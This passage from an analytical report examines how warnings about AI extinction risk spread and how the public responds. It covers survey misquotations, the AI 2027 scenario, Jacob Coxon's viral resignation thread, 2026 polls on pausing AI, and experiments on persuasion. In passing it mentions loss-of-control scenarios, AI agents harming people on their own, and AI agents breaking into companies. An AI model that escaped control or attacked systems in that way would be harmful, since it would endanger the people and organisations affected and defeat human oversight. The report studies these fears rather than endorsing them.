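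Another version asked about the same outcomes from future AI advances in general. Its median was 5 percent, lower than the first version's, although it covers every catastrophe in the first version and more, so its probability should be at least as high. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, because different people answered the two versions, or that the more specific story might have sounded more likely. People quoting the survey could choose either median, and the higher one became widely quoted.

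| Version | Whose view | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half of the 162 people who answered one question | Extinction or similar disempowerment because people can't control AI |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, talk, March 2023 | Half of AI researchers | Extinction because people can't control AI |
| Harris, Raskin and Yuval Noah Harari, *The New York Times*, March 2023 | Half of more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI |
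| Aaron Scher, TVW, 2026 | The median surveyed AI researcher | AI "kills us all" |

Harris and Raskin, who run a nonprofit critical of technology companies, left out both the small sample and the possibility that humanity survives without power. Their essay with Harari included disempowerment but gave the size of the whole survey for a question that fewer than a quarter of the respondents had answered. It also made the respondents sound closer to the AI companies than they were. AI Impacts had contacted them because they published at conferences, and many worked at universities. The essay opened by asking readers whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. Plane engineers know the machine and have records of earlier crashes, while the researchers were guessing about systems that nobody had built. Scher kept the more careful word "surveyed"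 but left out disempowerment.

Later results mostly supported the number, which makes the distortion less serious. AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023 and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15 percent. The median was again 10 percent for the question about control and 5 percent for the general one, and it was also 5 percent for a new version limited to the next 100 years. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is the top of the range. The low response rate remains a problem because researchers who worry about AI may be more or less willing than others to answer. A fair summary would be that 40 to 50 percent of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

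### The reach of *AI 2027*

*The New York Times* covered *AI 2027* on the day it appeared in April 2025, and Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it that day on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. These are the project's own figures, and the visitor count doesn't measure how much of the scenario people read.

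*AI 2027* reached a larger audience on video. In July 2025, AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, released a dramatization that collected millions of views. Video suits a scenario because it can show the events in order, but it suits a forecast less well because a narrator can say once that the story is only one possibility and then spend half an hour showing it happen. The title creates a similar problem in every medium, since any headline that names *AI 2027* repeats the year without the authors' later explanation that their median dates were after 2027.

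The scenario's reach is weak evidence that it persuaded its readers, as Vice President JD Vance's response shows. In May 2025, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In one of the scenario's endings, that same fear about China leads to human extinction.

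### Coxon's resignation thread

Jacob Coxon's seven-post resignation thread on X spread much faster. Axios reported that the main post passed 115 million views on September 9, 2026, the day after he published it. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that it had reached 169 million by September 13, 28 times the views of safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

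X counts a view when someone scrolls past a post, and it can count the same user more than once. On September 10, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had exceeded 100 million views, while another Fortune (2026) article said that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people". The second claim could be true only if almost nobody saw the post twice.

News organizations then carried the thread beyond X. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon was on Wikipedia within a day, and he gave interviews to Axios, Wired and CBS News. Fortune's article on the viral post noted that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. According to the article, the reach and the political moment were new, but the argument wasn't obviously new. Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he couldn't easily be accused of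 promoting the company for money. This may have helped the thread reach more people, and so may the OpenAI break-in two months earlier, but view counts don't show how much each contributed.

At least one retelling seems to have combined Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction with Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* gives Hubinger's estimate as above 10 percent within the next decade, unless there is stronger regulation or the companies slow down together. The summary by paddo gives it as "over 10% this decade", which matches Coxon's deadline and omits the condition.

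Coxon's accusation spread more easily than his qualification of it. In the thread he said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but was worried about what pressure to race might lead to, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Someone who saw only the thread would have missed this. Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples. That is a fair objection to the charge of irresponsibility, though documents about past conduct would do little to show whether AI could kill everyone by 2030.

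The thread got attention, but its view count doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been calling for AI safeguards and regulation.

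## Surveys of the public and of officials

Four national polls about AI came out in the month after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, and in each, most Americans were worried. A poll is better evidence of opinion than the thread's view count, but people's answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. A lawmaker could cite one of these polls to show that the public wants to pause AI development, and another to show that hardly anyone wants to stop it.

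### The polls of September and October 2026

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. Seventeen percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Together, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up to "about two-thirds."

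The 17 percent who chose the strongest answer were more pessimistic in that answer than almost all of the people who had been warning them. Even Tegmark's "well over 50 percent" was for losing control, and only if the race continued unchecked. Many of the 17 percent may have wanted to show that they were very worried, or may have been thinking of the distant future, since "eventually" sets no deadline. These explanations seem more likely than one American in six really being more pessimistic than the researchers.

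Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which adds up to the 73 percent in the headline. Quinnipiac measured concern, whereas Politico measured perceived probability, so the two figures aren't estimates of the same thing. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned about it.

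Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. Respondents had to pick the greater worry, so the 33 percent excludes anyone who feared both but feared misuse slightly more. The share of Americans who fear the loss of control that Kokotajlo described to the Senate may therefore be higher. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people misusing them.

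The fourth poll came from the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on October 8 that 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the lowest share for any priority in AP's report, although China had taken up much of the Senate hearing the week before.

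Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver and one of the respondents AP interviewed, brought up *The Terminator* and said people could relate to it, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He would probably count toward the 8 in 10 who want AI under human control, as would someone who had read *AI 2027* and expected to die, so a lawmaker can't tell from the percentage how many people have each concern.

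### "Stop", "slow" and "pause"

Pollsters have asked about slowing AI since 2023. In summer 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 people whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported the results. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked adults about an immediate pause until developers had proven advanced AI safe. Along with the September 2026 polls, these surveys show how much a question's wording affects the answers.

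| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | Slowing down or speeding up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two-thirds in favor |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks because AI is "good enough", or further development for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
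| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | How fast AI should develop | most favor slowing down, very few stopping |

Support for some kind of halt ranges from very few people to nearly two-thirds. The later polls took place within about two weeks of each other, so changing opinion can't explain the differences between them.

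The number of options explains some of the difference. Politico offered two, pausing AI development or continuing it, so people who wanted it to slow down had to choose one of those or say they didn't know. Twenty-two percent of respondents said they didn't know. Quinnipiac offered "slow down", which was the most popular answer. If Politico had included it, support for a pause might well have fallen below 48 percent.

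Wording also matters. A bare "stop" sounds permanent. Quinnipiac's "stop" lasted only until the systems' safety could be evaluated, so it was more like a pause, which may be why 30 percent chose it when so few did in the CBS poll. Politico's version combined two claims, that today's AI is good enough and that development should pause to reduce risks. A cancer patient hoping for better medical AI might accept the second and reject the first. The Future of Life Institute's version required proof of safety, a much higher standard than an evaluation. A pause with that condition could last indefinitely, which few respondents are likely to have considered.

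In the same Future of Life Institute survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. More than a third must therefore have supported both this and an immediate pause. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed with any proposal that sounded cautious.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about controlling AI. *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's report, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84 percent wanted Congress to make sure someone addressed the risk of losing control, and 82 percent said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show that it was controllable. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and agreeing is easier when, as here, the statements mention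 no drawbacks.

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, asked an even looser question in September 2025. It asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave examples ranging from nuclear weapons to blackmail. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Respondents could say yes if they thought a dangerous use was merely possible, and someone who expected nothing worse than blackmail gave the same answer as someone who expected an engineered pandemic.

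Support for regulation persists, however, when pollsters mention a drawback, so it is not just a product of leading questions. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favored making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in 10 of the 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 chose a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question was a fairer test than the one in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), where 77 percent preferred getting AI right to rushing and risking mistakes.

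Voters also seem to prefer rules to a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when voters in the June poll chose between pairs of policies, mandatory safety and security standards won every time. The institute campaigns for such standards, so its choice of alternatives may have favored them. But the result is consistent with Quinnipiac's poll, in which more people wanted to slow down than to stop.

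The margin of error doesn't include any of these uncertainties. It measures only how far a result may be off because of who happened to be in the sample. Politico's margin was 2.2 points. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of 0.6 points for a poll of tens of thousands of midterm voters. Polling that many people makes the result more precise, but it would not correct for a misleading question.

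News outlets change the wording further when they summarize the polls. In Politico's poll, the alternative to a pause was to continue development because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) described the 31 percent who chose this option as believing that development "should continue unabated", but someone could choose it and still want safety tests.

### Where opinion has changed

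Quinnipiac's polls show no sign that public opinion about AI's harm in daily life changed over the summer of 2026, which brought the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's thread and Amodei's call to slow down. Quinnipiac's question is one of the few that pollsters asked both before and after these events. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent thought the opposite. In September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent. The two-point drop is smaller than the March survey's margin of error alone, which was 3.3 points.

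The larger shift came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: government does too little to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
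| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (December 2025) |

The rises of 11 and 14 points are much too large to be due to chance, but the change on regulation is small enough that it might be. Fox's rise is probably real, though the two-year gap makes it hard to link to any event. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

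In a series by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), attitudes toward AI improved for two years before becoming less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults. Fox found more worry over much of the same period, so the surveys don't consistently show opinion worsening since 2023. People may have become more positive about AI at work while becoming more worried about where it was heading, or the two surveys may have measured different things.

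The flat result between March and September is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who started to fear extinction in September might still think that AI helps with their emails. Quinnipiac reported no question about human survival in March, so its 73 percent has no baseline. Other polls can't supply one either. In a poll of registered voters that ended on June 3, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, 37 percent of adults told Politico that AI destroying humanity was almost certain or a significant risk. The 10-point difference doesn't measure a rise in concern, because a person who thinks the chance is 15 percent could call it significant but not likely.

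Several pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast. In early 2026, 6 in 10 voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 percent in an Economist and YouGov poll in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in October. These results probably differ because the pollsters asked different people different questions. A real trend would mean that concern rose in the spring and fell after the summer's break-in, which would be strange. Fox asked voters about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. These differences might also explain why voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast" in Fox's poll, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among the young.

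In 2023, 72 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to slow AI development. In September 2026, 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose either slowing it down or stopping it. The questions differ too much to conclude that support rose, but the results suggest that a large majority already wanted slower development three years before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63 percent of voters in September 2023 wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, so that idea wasn't new to the public in 2026 either.

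### How far the parties agree

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found little polarization between the parties on AI compared with issues such as immigration and inflation. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, said that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted an off switch. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. Harris voters were also more likely to favor a pause, by 58 percent to 44 percent. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

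One explanation is that the gap grows as a question gets closer to a subject on which Trump has taken a side. He had publicly opposed slowing AI down, while nobody in either party had come out against an off switch. If so, people agree on safety measures partly because politicians haven't yet fought over them, and a serious bill could reduce that agreement. But these are different polls with different samples, so the pattern is only suggestive. Trump's opposition also had not turned most of his voters against a pause, which 44 percent of them favored, while 40 percent favored continuing.

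### How much the issue weighs with voters

Most of these polls prompted people to think about AI before asking their opinion. *The Argument*, a political magazine, also measured how important voters consider AI relative to other issues. In its survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

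If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent thought it likely and ranked AI highly. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue didn't expect it to wipe out humanity. They presumably named it for other reasons, such as jobs.

"Don't care" is too strong, however, because a person can take extinction seriously and still rank rent and health care above it, particularly if they think it is decades away or that Congress can't prevent it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared this to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make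 AI salient. The Hugging Face attack came six weeks after their poll, but it harmed a company that most voters had probably never heard of.

AI seemed to have become much more important to voters by the midterm election on November 3. In an NBC exit poll, over half of respondents said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The poll result supports a mandate to act on AI or data centers, but it is very weak evidence of what voters think about takeoff.

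NBC's question combined AI with data centers, which makes the answers hard to interpret. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65 percent of adults opposed a new AI data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent cited water use and 41 percent cited noise. A voter angry about electricity bills would have told NBC that AI and data centers mattered a great deal, even without having heard a forecast of superintelligence.

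When surveys ask people whether something influenced their vote, a large share also tend to say yes. According to CBS News (2026), roughly 9 in 10 voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. "More than half" is not especially high compared with these figures.

Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reported on an NBC poll that asked voters for the single most important issue facing the country. The economy was chosen by 39 percent, the state of democracy by 33 percent and immigration by 14 percent, followed by health care, foreign policy and crime. AI wasn't one of the six options, so neither campaigners for AI safety nor their opponents can use the results to show whether voters thought it was important. A better question would let voters name an issue in their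 own words, and then ask those who said "AI" what about it concerned them.

### Whether the public believes the warnings

Politico's poll asked why the heads of AI companies warn that the technology could kill everyone. About half of respondents thought these leaders believed their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

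The second view is close to that of the 73 scientists who told von der Leyen in 2025 that the company heads' predictions of human-level AI were "marketing statements". The poll treats the two motives as alternatives, but an executive could sincerely fear AI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. Sincerity also doesn't make a forecast correct, and some people who think Amodei means what he says think he is wrong.

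Belief in the leaders' sincerity is surprisingly common given how few people trust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24 percent had some or a lot. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans don't trust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. This makes sense if people give more weight to statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests. Many may reason that a company wouldn't call its own product deadly unless it had to, although the 26 percent apparently think it could have other reasons.

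Distrust of AI companies could also make people more willing to restrict them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a nationally representative survey from 2023 to study support for soft regulation, such as slowing development, and strong regulation, such as banning certain systems. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more tended to support both kinds, while people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. These correlations can't show that losing trust in a company makes anyone favor a ban.

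A difficulty for lawmakers is that someone who wants AI to slow down may still oppose a particular bill because of who would enforce it. In Fox's poll from early 2026, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023. In its December poll, voters split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

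### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Surveys of officials are much rarer than surveys of the public. In an early one, published in 2021, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 690 local officials in the United States about uses of AI and found more support for self-driving cars than for surgery by autonomous machines. The survey was about adopting particular technologies, so it provides little evidence of how officials would respond to a forecast of superintelligence.

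In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked broader questions, mostly about the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. They surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in the spring of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it.

Across both years combined, 83 percent of the officials expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 64 percent worse data security. Fifty-three percent expected threats to American democracy. Sixty-two percent expected AI to help innovation. Forty-eight percent thought it would reduce jobs in their community, and 17 percent thought it would increase them. The officials were less sure about international conflict and the probability of a war between great powers, with about a quarter answering "don't know" on each.

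Their views of the more distant future changed the most. In 2022, 37 percent thought the overall effect of AI up to 2100 would be positive and 35 percent thought it would be negative. A year later, 22 percent said positive and 55 percent said negative. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose more among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, than among Democrats, from 75 to 84 percent.

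Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT. Warnings about AI may have been one, since the second wave took place in the same weeks as Altman's first Senate hearing and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and some officials had probably just read about both. Answers to a question about overall effects to 2100 can't distinguish officials influenced by the warnings from those who had tried ChatGPT and disliked what it might do to schools. The survey's main findings don't include when officials expected superintelligence or how likely they thought a loss of control was.

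Officials of both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do, but Democrats were consistently more willing to support policies in response. The 2026 polls of the public showed a similar pattern, with the parties differing less over the danger than over a pause. This suggests that persuading Republican officials that a forecast is right may not be enough to win their support for a particular law.

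Fifty-two percent of the officials said they wouldn't feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent said they would. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. That expectation now looks wrong for members of the New York City Council, who heard testimony about losing control of AI in October 2026. Local officials gave these answers in 2023, before AI agents could break into companies, and their views may have changed since.

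### What members of Congress believe

Very little is known about what national legislators privately believe about the forecasts. The survey of local officials provides no direct evidence of this, because it included nobody from state or federal government. Local officials such as township trustees don't get private briefings from Geoffrey Hinton or dozens of meetings with OpenAI, and they are less likely to have to defend their answers on national television.

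Researchers mostly have to infer lawmakers' beliefs from what they say and sign in public, which is an unreliable guide. For example, when Hawley said he wasn't sure AI would lead to extinction, he could have meant a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

An anonymous survey could help if it asked members of Congress for every part of a forecast: what they expect to happen, by when, how likely it is and what would change their minds. It would also have to establish who filled it in, since a busy member might hand it to an aide. Staff are worth surveying separately, but anonymity would be hard to guarantee for either group. With only 100 senators, a table that broke down the answers by party, state and committee could easily identify one, and a senator who privately expected a catastrophe might not want voters to know.

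## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

Polls can show that people worry about AI, but not whether a warning made them worry. Randomized experiments can show this, but researchers have run few on warnings about AI. These experiments have mostly tested the claims that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and that it fails to move people to act.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

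*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

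Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they ran many tests.

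| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
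| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the effects on immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 points in May, just missed significance after the adjustment. The adjustment reduces false alarms by making distraction harder to detect, so it made Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion of no distraction easier to reach. The June experiment is better evidence for that conclusion because it was larger, and a rough calculation from its unadjusted P value suggests that it rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The May result may have been due to chance or to differences in design. Half of the May participants were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind,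 whereas those in June rated all of them.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm, if they occurred, about the same. They probably thought human extinction would be worse than biased decisions, but they may have given both a high score on a scale that stopped at ten. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much worse they thought extinction would be.

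The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction doesn't make someone care less about bias or job losses. Some people concluded more than that. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes had been just as categorical on social media, but in the University of Zurich's announcement she made a more careful claim, which the evidence supports, that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

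A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose among them. When the House of Lords committee warned about distraction in 2024, it was worried about the government's attention, which these experiments didn't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly says the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

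Critics who make the institutional claim also have to support several steps in their argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Even if investment rose, the talk might not have caused it. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry, which seems a simpler explanation. And even if the talk attracted money, this wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms. An experiment with headlines can't settle these questions. The search and grant data from 2023 bear more directly on the institutional claim and also showed little sign of distraction, but they were weak evidence.

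### A book talk at Harvard

A headline takes seconds to read, so it may have much less effect than a full argument. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed his case for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

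About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed the surveys before and after it. The main question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was, because a median of ranges can only move by a whole range. Sixty-one percent of respondents did not change their answer, 33 percent went up and 7 percent went down. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

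Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed had little room to grow from 93 percent and rose to 96 percent. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 attendees who had heard a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 percent raised theirs and 3 percent lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, but two experts are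 too few to support this explanation. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might underestimate how much they had known.

Experts may also change their views less because they already have specific objections. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts commented on a reading about catastrophic risk and named what they thought was the top misconception about it. One named the belief that catastrophe is impossible, and another named the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harm to society.

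The Harvard study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the least impressed were the most likely to leave early, the matched answers would exaggerate the effect. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already about ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Soares was also evaluating his own talk, which his co-author had moderated.

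Confidence also rose, especially among people who had heard only a little about the subject. They gained 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but researchers disagree about the question, so an hour's talk on it could reasonably have left people less certain.

A pilot experiment by Noah C. Wilson has a similar problem. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. They were reporting their own change in concern, and they could easily have guessed which answer the material was meant to produce.

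### Stories about people's own lives

Whereas *AI 2027* tells every reader the same story, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own lives. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. Language models use the form to write an opening in which a policy risk has become real, predict how it would affect that person, and sketch a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the program suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

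Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two randomized experiments. In the first, with 1,007 participants, one group used the program to write a story about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to grants that train doctors. In the second, with 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts an ordinary day. In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert-written short story on the same subject, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterward, all participants answered questions about policy and about how near the risk felt to their own lives (psychological closeness).

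| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Psychological closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 would mean the average person who co-wrote the policy story felt closer to the risk than about 64 percent of people who read the vignette. The vignette in the science experiment was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so it may have been a weak comparison for a story about funding cuts. The satellite vignette was a fairer comparison because it described the everyday consequences of an attack, and the effect on closeness was almost the same.

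The program changed policy attitudes much more in the satellite experiment than in the science funding experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had settled views on satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes toward it. But the experiments also used different attitude questions. The science experiment had only two, and one asked how much the participant had personally benefited from American science, which a person could answer the same way even after becoming much more worried about future cuts.

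Neither experiment was about AI takeoff. In 2023, superintelligence was probably more like satellite security, because few people had a firm opinion about it. By late 2026, it was getting heavy news coverage and the president had taken a position on slowing AI, so a personal story might change attitudes less than the satellite result suggests.

Some takeoff scenarios would also be hard to turn into a story about someone's life. A participant can imagine being unable to pay by card for a day, but there is no daily life to describe after everyone dies. A story could cover an earlier stage, such as losing a job to AI, but the participant might then think mainly about their job. Some people in the science experiment similarly said they had concentrated on their own predicament and forgotten about funding as a policy.

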